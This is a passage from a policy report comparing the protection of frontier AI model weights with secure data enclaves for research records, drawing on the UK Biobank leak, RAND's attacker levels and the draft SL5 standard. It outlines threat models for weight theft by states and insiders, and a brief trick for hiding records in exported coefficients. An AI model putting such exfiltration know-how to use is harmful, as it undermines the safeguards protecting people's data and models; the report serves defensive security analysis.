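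Leaked records can become more dangerous with age. A participant whose record leaked in 2026 might mention an old operation on social media in 2030, and that detail could be enough to identify the record. The AI agents that search for such details will probably be better and cheaper by then.

The people whose data has leaked can do little about it either. Most of the participants who withdrew after the Xianyu incident chose the option that bars any further use of their data. That binds UK Biobank and its researchers, but not someone with a leaked copy. Similarly, a hospital can correct a mistaken diagnosis in its own files, but not in a leaked copy. Data holders therefore can't correct leaked records, just as developers can't patch leaked weights.

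### Which leak is harder to undo

The argument that a weight leak is harder to undo than a data leak is strongest for the first few months. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. A thief who takes a model at its release removes that time. If the weights become public, as LLaMA's did, every attacker gets the model at once.

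Although defenders can't patch a stolen model, they can patch the software it attacks. Once a hospital has repaired a flaw, the model can no longer exploit it there. However, the repair can briefly help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were published but before users received them. A few weeks can therefore matter a great deal. Some of the damage will also last. If someone uses a stolen model to copy a hospital's patient files, the patients' diagnoses will still be exposed after the model becomes obsolete within a year or two.

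| Harm | Does it fade? |
|---|---|
| Routine fraud and hacking with stolen weights | It continues, but the theft adds little once free models can do the same |
| Attacks on flaws that only the stolen model can find | Yes, as defenders repair the flaws |
| Misuse of an ability that no open model has | Only when defences improve or an open model catches up |
| Damage done before open models catch up | Often not |
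| Exposure of someone's income or address | Mostly, over several years |
| Exposure of a diagnosis | Not in the person's lifetime, though it may come to matter less |
| Exposure of a genome | No, and relatives remain affected after the person's death |

The third row is the main exception to the rule that stolen weights lose their value in months. That rule depends on open developers continuing to publish models close to the frontier. If they agreed to withhold models that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, a model with that ability stolen from a closed developer could keep its advantage for years, which would make the theft more serious.

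For most crime, though, the claim gets the comparison backwards, because leaked weights add less and less to what criminals could do without them, while a leaked diagnosis or genome exposes a person for life. Safeguards for research data therefore have to work for longer. At the current pace of AI progress, delaying the theft of a frontier model by a year would remove most of the thief's advantage, but UK Biobank's genomes would be just as revealing a year later.

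## How threat assessments rate records and weights as targets for hostile states

Many people who want strict security for weights assume that hostile states would go to far greater lengths to get them than to get research records. If so, an enclave built to contain researchers would be far too weak to stop those states. Security specialists have worked out in some detail how a state could steal weights but have done much less to show what the weights would be worth to it. A state that steals a frontier model may have only a few months before free models catch up, but those months could be very valuable to an intelligence service.

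### RAND's scale of attackers

Most of this work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) based on published sources and interviews with 32 experts. The researchers sorted attackers into five levels by the people, time and money behind a single operation:

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
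| 3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

An insider at level 3 has far less money and skill than a crime syndicate but starts with access to sensitive systems. The two share a level because defending against either takes a similar investment.

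The researchers then listed 38 methods that could help someone steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software and bribing staff to armed break-ins. They included a method if they found a real attack that had used it, and accepted a few others because experts considered them likely to emerge or knew of cases that were not public. Some methods are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker remote control of a device.

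With the experts' help, the researchers scored how feasible each method was at each level, from 1 to 5. The score estimates how likely one operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. A score of 5 therefore doesn't mean the attacker would probably steal a frontier model from a well-defended company.

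RAND used the scores to define five security levels, each meant to stop attackers at the same level. A defence belongs in security level 4 if the method it counters scored above 1 for state agencies at level 4 but only 1 for attackers at lower levels. Eight of the 38 methods were feasible only for attackers at levels 4 and 5, so a developer worried only about criminals could ignore them.

None of these steps measures what a state would gain from the weights. The $1 billion at level 5 is what an attacker might be able to spend, which is weak evidence of what it would pay for a particular model. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. A state that could train an equally good model for that price would have no reason to spend $1 billion stealing one.

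### Why a state might want weights

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes RAND's level 5 attacker as its main adversary. It focuses mainly on a company that has almost automated AI research. Such a company would gain more from using its model to make discoveries and build better models than from selling access to it. A state that stole the model could try to do the same, and the draft predicts that states will have strong reasons either to acquire this ability or to stop a rival from getting it.

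This argument is plausible for a model that can do most of an AI researcher's work, but it doesn't extend to every closed model. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, makes a similar distinction. He thinks a national AI project needs security level 5 only if keeping out states' top-priority operations is critical, according to a correction to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), which originally reported him as saying that any such project would need it. RAND believes that even the most capable states run just a handful of such operations, so a state would have to weigh stealing a model against stealing a rival's military secrets.

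The taskforce behind the report by Hurel and colleagues looked at risks from giving outside evaluators access. It was convened by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Its Access-Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to seven categories of risk, and to "weaponisation", meaning real-world harm done with the model. These are its ratings for reading a model's internals, including its weights, and for sending the model queries:

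| Risk | Read access | Query access |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | Medium | Low |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Bypassing the model's safeguards | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | High | Low |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts its purpose | Not applicable | Medium |
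| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium |

A "high" rating means that the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. The high rating for theft makes sense, since someone who can read the weights is well placed to copy them. Query access gets a medium rating for theft because the taskforce counts distillation as theft.

A more serious limitation for enclave designers is that the matrix gives read access a single rating, which covers both an evaluator who sees a few activations and one who can read every weight. An enclave might allow the first and prevent the second. The categories can also obscure what happened in real cases. The taskforce lists the LLaMA leak as an accidental exposure, even though somebody posted the files deliberately.

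Hurel and colleagues say states and competitors are the most likely to steal models. Like RAND, they rate ways of attacking a model but don't estimate what a state would gain from stealing one.

### Bulk personal data as a security asset

Governments also worry about hostile states obtaining large collections of personal records. A US Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, restricts deals that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to sensitive data about Americans. It applies once the data cover more than a certain number of people within 12 months:

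| Type of data | Applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale molecular data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Personal finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

The rule sets no minimum amount for data on the precise location of devices at listed government sites, or for data marketed as being about current or recent government staff. It bans selling bulk data to buyers in the six countries, and any deal that gives them bulk genetic data. It allows some employment, investment and supplier agreements if the American company follows set security requirements.

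The presidential order behind the rule, signed in February 2024, warns that a hostile government could use the data to track and profile Americans, including soldiers and officials, and then blackmail or spy on them. Such a government could also use the data to intimidate journalists and dissidents or to improve its own AI. The order also warns that these governments are increasingly able to re-identify people by combining large datasets, so the rule covers de-identified and even encrypted data.

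Threat assessments judge the risk to records differently from enclaves, which focus on each person's privacy. Someone could suffer if one neighbour reads her record, but a foreign intelligence service would have little use for it. The service gains from having enough records to search for the few people it cares about. Datasets can also be more useful together. A file of hospital visits reveals more when the service can match it to travel bookings and to the background checks stolen from the US Office of Personnel Management. By contrast, a second stolen model of about the same ability gives the thief little that the first didn't.

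The rule shows that the US government takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't prove that states have used research data in these ways. Not every government sets the same limits. In April 2025 the NIH barred institutions in the same six countries from using its controlled-access repositories, while UK Biobank was still admitting researchers from China a year later.

The rule also covers some AI models. One of its examples is a chatbot that can reproduce the bulk personal data it was trained on. A company that knowingly licenses the chatbot to a buyer in one of the six countries breaks the ban on selling the data. The example concerns what the model has memorised, so the rule would not cover a model that could break into a hospital's network but had memorised no personal data.

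### The intruder that data enclaves expect

Data enclaves are usually designed to guard against an approved researcher who is careless, curious or willing to break the rules, a much weaker opponent than a hostile state. Training addresses carelessness, the promise not to re-identify anyone addresses curiosity, and output checking should catch much of what gets past both. These controls depend on the office knowing who its users are and on most of them wanting to keep their access.

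For data released outside enclaves, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office recommends imagining a "motivated intruder" who is reasonably competent, wants to identify somebody, and can search the internet, visit libraries and ask around. The test assumes no hacking skills and no burglary. On RAND's scale, this intruder would probably rank below level 1, where attackers may have some professional knowledge of computer security.

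RAND would put a dishonest researcher inside an enclave at level 3 because of their access, even though they may have no more money or technical skill than an amateur. An enclave that can guard against dishonest users deals with part of the threat at level 3. It may still have little defence against a professional gang attacking from outside, let alone a foreign agency that spends a year recruiting one of the enclave's administrators.

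UK Biobank's leak in April 2026 suggests that even the expected attacker can succeed, since borrowing a colleague's access takes little skill. A state could have done the same with very little effort. States may therefore steal records because they are easy to steal as well as valuable, so the effort a state puts into a theft is a poor measure of what it hopes to gain.

### Whether a state could use a stolen model

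The case for weights being far more valuable than records is weaker if the thief lacks the chips to run them. China is the obvious test, because the US restricts its access to the best chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

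*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei makes fewer AI chips than Nvidia and each is less powerful, so its total output of computing power is roughly 25 times smaller.

However, a spy agency would not need to serve millions of customers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The criminals in the earlier thought experiment needed a server with eight H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s but have more memory. At eight chips per copy, the number of copies that Horinger could run would be roughly

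81,000 / 8 ≈ 10,000

This is a crude estimate, because Huawei's chips have different amounts of memory and the agency would have to adapt the model's software to them. A frontier model could also need several times as many chips. Even so, a thousand copies searching for software flaws day and night would use only about a tenth of the site. A shortage of chips would limit how widely China could offer a stolen model to businesses and the public, but it probably wouldn't prevent spying or hacking.

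The chip shortage would matter much more for automated AI research, which is the draft SL5 standard's main reason for expecting states to want weights. An automated researcher has to test its ideas, often by training other models, so a state with few chips could steal the model and still have too few to run those experiments. But the shortage also makes theft more attractive, because stealing a finished model saves all the computing power needed to train it, and that saving is worth most to a state with few chips.

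Chinese companies also have other sources of computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, estimates that China rents foreign data-centre capacity equivalent to a million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That is more than ten times Horinger's capacity. But an intelligence service would take a considerable risk by putting stolen American weights on servers that a foreign company controls. Chips inside China would be safer. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips in Inner Mongolia, all for inference. The timing depends on how many Huawei can make.

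### Other routes to the same ability

A state may also be able to get much of the benefit of a stolen model without stealing the weights. Chinese companies have used smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation to stay close to American developers. In the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Parekh (2026) describes efforts by the US government and AI companies in November 2026 to block all three, and suggests that the American lead could grow from between three and six months to nine. This is one commentator's reading of recent news, but if he is right, stealing weights will become more attractive as the alternatives become harder to use.

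Stolen know-how may suit a state with few chips even better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 which found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over a year, that reduces the requirement by a factor of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

A state that obtained a full year's worth of methods it didn't already have could therefore get almost as much from its chips as it would from three times as many. It would need good engineers to apply the methods, but China has many.

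China could also wait several months for open-weight models to catch up, and its own developers publish some of the best. Russia and North Korea can download the same models.

It is also unclear how much China's leaders want the kind of AI that the draft SL5 standard describes. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that they aimed to put AI to use, not to build artificial general intelligence. If so, a model whose main strength was AI research would appeal to them less. But this would matter little to an intelligence service that wanted a model that was better at hacking, and leaders can change their goals once they see what a rival has built.

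This evidence suggests that a new frontier model is worth far more to a hostile state than an ordinary enclave file, such as a survey of incomes and illnesses. A state could use the model against thousands of targets but would struggle to find any use for most of the survey. The difference is much less certain for genomes, location histories or background checks on officials, which are likely to stay useful for longer than the model keeps its advantage.

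### Weights under US export controls

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department created the first export control specifically for model weights, as part of a wider rule on the spread of AI. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions mainly for companies from the US and 18 close partners. Openly published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open one. Older closed models would therefore have become exempt as open ones overtook them.

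Companies never had to comply with the requirements, which were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. By early 2026 it had neither formally repealed the rule nor replaced the control on weights. General restrictions on helping foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence could still apply to a company that sent weights abroad. The measures that Parekh describes from November 2026 deal with chips, rented computing power and distillation.

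As a result, in early 2026 a company that sold the de-identified genomes of 101 Americans to a Chinese buyer would have broken a rule written for such sales, while the rule written for weights was not being enforced. This doesn't show that officials considered genomes more valuable, because a developer already has strong commercial reasons not to give its best model to a rival, whereas data brokers make money by selling records. Export controls would not stop a thief. They matter more for enclaves, because they could determine whether a foreign evaluator may receive a copy of the weights or has to work on the developer's machines.

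### What expert panels can and cannot establish

Threat assessments rely on expert judgement because states keep their operations secret. National security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they know of never become public. A study based only on published cases would therefore underestimate what states can do, and interviews are one of the few ways to correct for this. Panels are also good at finding gaps in a list of threats and showing where specialists agree. RAND's experts, for example, largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the danger from insiders.

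The experts agreed much less about the most capable attackers, so the scores are least reliable for hostile states. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the 38 methods. RAND describes the published scores as a rough centre of opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments that the researchers could not average.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead asked experts to answer yes or no on whether each attack was feasible, then converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean that nearly everyone thought an attack possible, even if they all thought it unlikely to succeed. The answers also depended on the experts' backgrounds. Several from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that expensive physical defences were worthwhile, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential against states.

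| Study | Who took part | Funding or status |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies and 6 from government | Gifts from RAND's supporters |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 2026 | 20 experts in AI and security | RAND's own income, and philanthropic gifts and grants |
| Hurel and colleagues, 2026 | 39 experts, including evaluators, government specialists and staff of AI companies | Support from Google |
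| Draft SL5 standard, 2026 | About 100 people on the technical side, including AI companies' security engineers and government specialists | Work of a non-profit task force |

Many of the participants had a stake in the results. A developer may want its models to seem important enough for states to steal, but it also has to pay for any security the experts recommend. Evaluators want more access, and security firms sell protection. Because these interests conflict, they don't produce one obvious bias. RAND says its donors have no influence on its findings. Excluding everyone with an interest would have excluded most of the people who know how the systems work.

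The agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the later RAND study and the draft SL5 standard both took their descriptions of attackers from the 2024 report. The attacker with 1,000 people and $1 billion who appears in all three documents is therefore a single estimate. At least three of the people whom RAND thanked in 2024, including Anthropic's Jason Clinton, also contributed to the SL5 draft.

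None of the four panels compared weights with personal records. Researchers could test the claim about their value by asking intelligence analysts which specific target, such as a new frontier model or the genomes of a million people, a state with a known number of chips and limited staff would rather steal. The answers would still be opinions, but they would address the comparison directly.

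## Vetting, project approval, contracts and penalties

Data enclaves rely heavily on users wanting to keep their access. Statistical offices vet researchers, approve their projects and make them sign agreements, and some researchers face prison if they break the rules. Although these measures weren't designed to stop a hostile state, they could still help protect model weights, because most people who ask to examine a frontier model aren't spies.

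### Accredited researchers

In the UK, everyone who handles or uses public authorities' data for research under the Digital Economy Act 2017 needs accreditation. A Research Accreditation Panel oversees the scheme for the UK Statistics Authority and publishes criteria for people, organisations and projects, according to *Digital Economy Act 2017*, an Office for National Statistics consultation on changing the criteria. The consultation set a closing date of 23 October 2026. The Authority's *Public Registers* list the researchers and projects that meet the criteria.

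UK Biobank checks that a project's leader and other members are genuine researchers. When it moved new projects to its platform in 2024, it introduced compulsory training that includes a course on confidentiality.

Schemes like these mainly prevent mistakes. Many researchers put UK Biobank's records on GitHub by accident, but hospitals have confirmed only two people who exported records to sell them. Better training might have prevented many of the accidents. Vetting could not have stopped either seller, because UK Biobank had never vetted them and both used a registered colleague's account.

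Vetting also checks for good faith, but people's motives can change afterwards. Culnane and colleagues point out that intelligence and police agencies vet their staff thoroughly and some still betray them. In a data enclave, a user may misuse the data just out of curiosity about a neighbour. Users are much more likely to give in to that curiosity if nobody reviews their searches, so vetting works best in an enclave that also audits its users.

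Accreditation for microdata is based on the assumption that nearly all approved users are honest and that their mistakes are the main danger. Outside evaluators of AI models are probably just as honest, but they are very unlikely to publish a terabyte of weights by accident. They are more likely to leave a password or a transcript of dangerous answers somewhere insecure. Hurel and colleagues recommend security training and rules for storing transcripts. Such training is worth having, though it does more to prevent unauthorised use of a model than leaked copies.

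### The draft SL5 standard's five levels

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives every position at a developer one of five "sensitivity levels", based on its access to protected models and critical systems. Each step up adds to the obligations of the level below:

| Sensitivity level | Checks | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
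| 3 | Disclosure form and closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and their referees | Reporting travel, and accepting two-person approval |
| 5 (weight custodians) | Same interviews, with the most intensive monitoring | Special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5.

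The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's security clearance questionnaire. A government can check the answers against records that a company has no right to see. The draft says that private vetting is inherently limited and leaves open whether it can be good enough against states. It suggests that developers may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. The doubt seems justified, because governments have all these advantages and still employ some people who turn out to be spies.

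The completed forms would also be a security risk. Hackers who broke into the US Office of Personnel Management stole millions of people's answers to similar questionnaires. A developer's collection would be much smaller, but it would list the debts, relatives and foreign contacts of the people who could access the weights. The developer would need to guard these records as carefully as a statistical office guards microdata.

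Vetting matters less if nobody can act alone. Under the draft, two authorised people must always be present in the secure areas, and critical operations on the weights need approval from two people, one of them a level 5 custodian. A foreign intelligence service would have to recruit or deceive both. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding with each person, and those chances were independent, its chance of succeeding with both would be one in a million. In practice the chances are not independent, because colleagues may be friends or answer to the same dishonest manager. The US government guidance that the draft builds on suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder.

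This two-person rule protects weights better than it protects records. A researcher in a data enclave can read the vet's diagnosis and remember it without a colleague at the next desk noticing. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights, so a thief has to copy the file, and the second person can refuse to approve the copy.

An outside evaluator would probably not need level 5 clearance, which involves the deepest checks. The draft lets people without it into the secure areas if a level 5 holder escorts them throughout and the developer logs everything they do. However, an escort who sees only a screen of code may not notice that the program is copying weights, so the developer would need escorts with considerable technical skill.

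### What project approval can limit

When a statistical office approves the economist's study of depression and earnings, it can leave the columns on diet and genetics out of her file. If she is dishonest, she can leak only what her project needed. This works because researchers need only part of the data to answer most questions about people.

Even for records, approval has become less restrictive over time. UK Biobank originally gave each project a specific dataset to answer a question stated in advance. In 2016 and 2017, when genetic data became available, it began to provide broader datasets for researchers to explore. This helps researchers find unexpected links between genes and disease, but reviewers can't limit a dataset to the relevant columns when no one yet knows which those are.

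Approval also relies on what applicants say they will do. Culnane and colleagues note that a dishonest researcher can describe a harmless project and then use the data for something else, and that honest projects seldom follow their plans exactly. UK Biobank knows of cases in which researchers used its data outside the approved project, sometimes for purposes other than health research.

A reviewer can rarely approve access to only part of a model's weights, because most experiments need the whole model. For example, if an evaluator wants to test whether a model changes its answers to match its users' politics, the developer can't share only the weights that deal with politics, because nobody knows how to separate them cleanly from the rest.

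A reviewer can still limit what the evaluator does with the model. Testing whether users can get round its safeguards may require only queries. The test for political pandering also needs activations, which the developer's machines can calculate and pass on without revealing the weights. Experiments that alter the model, such as fine-tuning, need what Hurel and colleagues call write access. They consider this the riskiest kind of access because it could let someone remove safeguards or plant hidden faults. They also recommend that the evaluator's credentials expire automatically on an end date set for each evaluation.

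These limits are useful but protect less than removing a column from a dataset. Genetic data that the office never gave the economist can't leak from her project. But an evaluator approved only for queries still uses a machine that holds the entire model, so a fault in the permissions could expose all of it.

### Criminal penalties, contracts and bans

US statistical agencies can appoint outside researchers as sworn agents, who then face the same penalties as staff. Under the federal law in govinfo's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, an agent who wilfully discloses confidential statistical information, knowing that the law forbids it, commits a felony with a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The separate law on census records has had a maximum prison term of five years since 1976, according to notes published by govinfo.

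In the UK, a researcher who deliberately or recklessly discloses personal information received under the Digital Economy Act can go to prison for up to two years. The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 also requires anyone who receives personal information from the national statistics board, directly or through someone else, to keep it confidential.

These laws protect information collected about people and organisations. The Digital Economy Act offence, for example, applies only if somebody could identify a particular person from the information, alone or combined with other published information, so it would not cover a model that had memorised nobody's data.

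Prosecutors could use trade-secret law instead. Hurel and colleagues cite a former Google employee whom the US Department of Justice charged in 2025 with economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison in the US, so someone who steals weights for a foreign government risks a longer sentence than someone who leaks a census return.

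*How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* (Jefferson and Smith, 2026) says that compliance at UK Biobank depended more on researchers' contractual obligations than on technical controls. Institutions sign an agreement that forbids them to sell or share the data and allows UK Biobank to audit whether they have deleted it. In June 2026, UK Biobank's oversight committee recommended that the organisation start using those audits and consider more extensive sanctions on researchers.

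After the listings appeared on Xianyu, UK Biobank banned four Chinese hospitals: Second Xiangya, Tongji, Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union. It may reconsider the bans on Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union when its investigation ends. Nobody has yet explained how identifiers issued to Beijing Chao-Yang's project ended up in one of the listings. Second Xiangya's lead researcher also had to delete records downloaded in earlier years, and UK Biobank said it would close the hospital's other projects.

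These bans punished the institutions that had signed the agreement. Neither of the two known sellers was a registered user, so the bans probably meant little to them. In late April, investigators at the UK's data protection regulator contacted UK Biobank about whether a third party had committed a criminal offence. The offence carries only a fine, which British authorities would struggle to collect from a seller in China.

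Banning an institution can still help, because it gives colleagues a reason to watch one another and protect their passwords. A developer could likewise threaten to ban an evaluation organisation. Hurel and colleagues also suggest contract terms for evaluators, including a ban on recording answers for distillation and a duty to destroy data when the work ends. Such terms are easy to apply to weights, but they restrain only people who expect the developer to enforce them.

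### Whom a penalty deters

A penalty is likely to deter someone who would act for gain if

q × S > G

where q is the chance of getting caught, S is what the punishment would cost them and G is what they would gain. Suppose a researcher thinks she has a 10% chance of getting caught, and that a conviction would cost her the equivalent of $2 million in lost earnings, legal bills and time in prison. She would then need to gain more than $200,000 to make the crime worthwhile. Few buyers would pay that for a survey of incomes and illnesses, so the threat probably works on the economist.

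A hostile state could easily pay more for a frontier model. RAND puts the budget of a leading state agency's standard operation at up to $10 million. The agency may not even need to offer money. If it threatens an evaluator's parents, the evaluator may see five years in prison as the lesser evil. The agency's own officers can stay in their own country, out of reach of the courts, and have no research careers to lose.

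The draft SL5 standard's rules on foreign contacts and travel are more useful against coercion than longer prison sentences. If an employee reports an approach early, the developer can suspend their access and help them. Employees will report approaches only if they trust the developer not to fire them for it.

Penalties therefore rely on users having more to lose than they could gain. This is true of most researchers in data enclaves and probably of most evaluators, whose careers depend on developers' trust. It isn't true of a foreign intelligence service or someone it has coerced.

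Fines cannot compensate for a leak that can't be reversed. The maximum fine under US statistical law is $250,000, which would give each person 50 cents if a court divided it among half a million participants. It would cover only about 0.3% of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, before counting any harm from misuse. Culnane and colleagues similarly argue that banning a user doesn't reduce the harm the user has already caused.

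Punishing people in proportion to the harm could make leaks worse. An evaluator who faced ruin for losing a password might hide the loss, and the developer would then cancel the password hours later than it could have. Hurel and colleagues propose both a duty to report incidents and legal protection for research done in good faith. A developer that adopted both could reserve its harshest sanctions for deliberate theft and treat promptly reported mistakes leniently.

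### How many users each regime could admit

A simple calculation shows how the size of the possible loss affects the number of people an enclave can admit. The figures are illustrative. Let p be the yearly chance that any one approved user causes a leak, L the loss from each leak, and B the expected loss that the enclave's owner will accept in a year. The number of users it can admit is then

N = B / (p × L)

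The UK Biobank case gives a very rough estimate of p. UK Biobank has had two confirmed sellers in the 20 months since it blocked most downloads. Divided by the 28,582 researchers it emailed, that is about 1 in 24,000 a year. Some leaks have probably gone unnoticed, so the table uses a higher figure, 1 in 10,000. The table sets B at $1 million.

| File | Assumed loss per leak | Users admitted |
|---|---|---|
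| Survey of incomes and illnesses | $10 million | 1,000 |
| Genomes of 500,000 people, at $200 each | $100 million | 100 |
| Frontier model at its release | $1 billion | 10 |
| The same model once free models have caught up | $10 million | 1,000 |
| Model that could help cause a catastrophe | $100 billion | None (0.1) |

On these assumptions, a developer could let a thousand outsiders examine an old model but only ten examine a new one, even though evaluation is most useful when a model is new. To give a thousand people access to the new model, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a leak per user from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. Better vetting alone is unlikely to achieve that, but vetting combined with a two-person rule and technical limits on copying might.

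The calculation wrongly treats users as independent. Colleagues share passwords, and a single flaw in the enclave's software could expose everyone's access. The calculation also uses the same p for every file, although thieves try harder to steal more valuable ones. If interest from states raised the yearly chance to 1 in 1,000, the developer could admit only one person to the new model.

The losses are guesses, because no theft of a closed frontier model has been publicly confirmed. The expected cost also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. Ten users with access to the new model create a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion. That has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1 million, but a $1 billion loss is much harder to recover from.

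The calculation should also include the developer's own staff. If 500 employees could copy the weights, the expected loss from them would be $50 million a year, and ten evaluators with the same access would add 2% to that loss. A developer that keeps evaluators out for security reasons while letting hundreds of employees copy the model has probably misjudged the main source of risk.

### The cost of excluding evaluators

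The calculation also leaves out the benefits of access. If ten evaluators had a 1% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cause $1 billion of damage, their work would be worth $10 million, ten times the expected loss from admitting them.

The main argument against strict vetting is that it can hinder independent research. Hurel and colleagues report that tight restrictions have limited where and how independent researchers can do meaningful tests, and that some large developers give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. They cite a warning by Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson that overly strict policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research".

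Some of the draft SL5 standard's obligations would be especially hard on outside evaluators. Level 3 restricts second jobs, but a university researcher who evaluates models already has another employer. Level 5 imposes restrictions that continue after people leave, which could deter anyone who hopes to work for a rival developer later. If the government took over the vetting, it might also exclude foreigners, since US security clearances are normally open only to citizens. The remaining evaluators might be competent, but there would be fewer of them, and they would be more alike and more dependent on the developer.

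It matters who does the vetting as well as how strict it is. A developer that chooses its own evaluators can reject a likely critic as a security risk, and outsiders cannot check the reason. UK researchers who want public authorities' data apply under criteria that ONS describes as published, and a separate panel oversees accreditation. Jefferson and Smith want independent accreditation for secure data environments too, because around 100 such environments in the UK currently decide many of their own protections.

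Independent accreditation would be worth copying for model weights. An outside body could check evaluators' identity, competence and conflicts of interest, while the developer reserved its most thorough vetting for people who could copy the model. A public register like the UK Statistics Authority's would show which evaluators had qualified, making it harder for a developer to reject a qualified critic without explanation.

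## Secure rooms, hardware enclaves and limits on what leaves

Vetting can't keep out a thief who logs in with an approved user's account, so an enclave also needs technical limits on what people can take away. Data enclaves rely mainly on output checking. For model weights, the draft SL5 standard instead limits how much data can leave in a given time. This can work because a weight file is much larger than a single record that could do harm if leaked.

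### Checking what a result contains

An output checker has to read what a result contains, because its size doesn't indicate how much harm it could do. Even a single number can be harmful, as with the average that reveals the Lower Marl vet's salary.

Even a careful checker can't stop a researcher from remembering what she has read. She could also hide records inside results that look harmless to the checker. For example, she could export 10,000 regression coefficients with six decimal places each, and replace the last three digits of each with digits that encode participants' records. Three digits carry about 10 bits, so the coefficients could hold about 12.5 kilobytes of hidden data, or 125 records of 100 bytes each.

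Rounding every coefficient to three decimal places would defeat this trick, and few dishonest researchers would go to such trouble. Output checking is much better at catching crude thefts and honest mistakes, which account for most of the known leaks from UK Biobank. The trick is also nearly useless for stealing weights, because a thief would need about 80 million such tables to take out a terabyte.

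### What UK Biobank has added since April 2026

When outsiders exported participants' records from UK Biobank's platform in April 2026, nobody was checking the files that left it. According to its oversight committee, UK Biobank had been planning an automated check since 2025, when it agreed with NHS England and the government to keep family doctors' records off the platform until the check was in place.

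The tender notice, UK Biobank's *"Airlock" Output Checking System* (2026), describes how the check should work. It appeared two months before the listings became known. One program would search each file for sensitive information and score how much it could disclose. A second would score the researcher's credibility from their record on UK Biobank's systems. Together the scores would produce a rating of red (fail), amber (unclear) or green (pass), and people would review the amber cases. UK Biobank estimated the contract at £2 million before tax.

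Both known sellers used a registered colleague's account, so the program would have scored the colleague's credibility instead of the seller's. The score for the file is more promising, because a table with one row per participant looks the same whoever exports it.

UK Biobank wanted to automate the check because it serves so many researchers. Its committee estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. The tender notice mentions 5,000 publications in the previous year, so 80 people working 220 days a year could spend about three and a half days on each publication. That is a lot of labour, and the notice describes manual checking as costly and fallible.

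UK Biobank first responded to the leak by suspending access while it introduced a strict limit on the size of exported files, with daily monitoring for suspicious behaviour, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. A size limit protects records poorly because they are small. At 100 bytes each, 10,000 records fit in one megabyte, an ordinary size for a file of research results, and a patient thief could export several files.

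By June the committee had decided that the platform should stay closed until UK Biobank could check outputs. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, then announced a compromise in which researchers would return in stages from September but could not download any results at first. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. Blocking every download is a stronger safeguard than any check, but it prevents researchers from exporting the results they need for papers.

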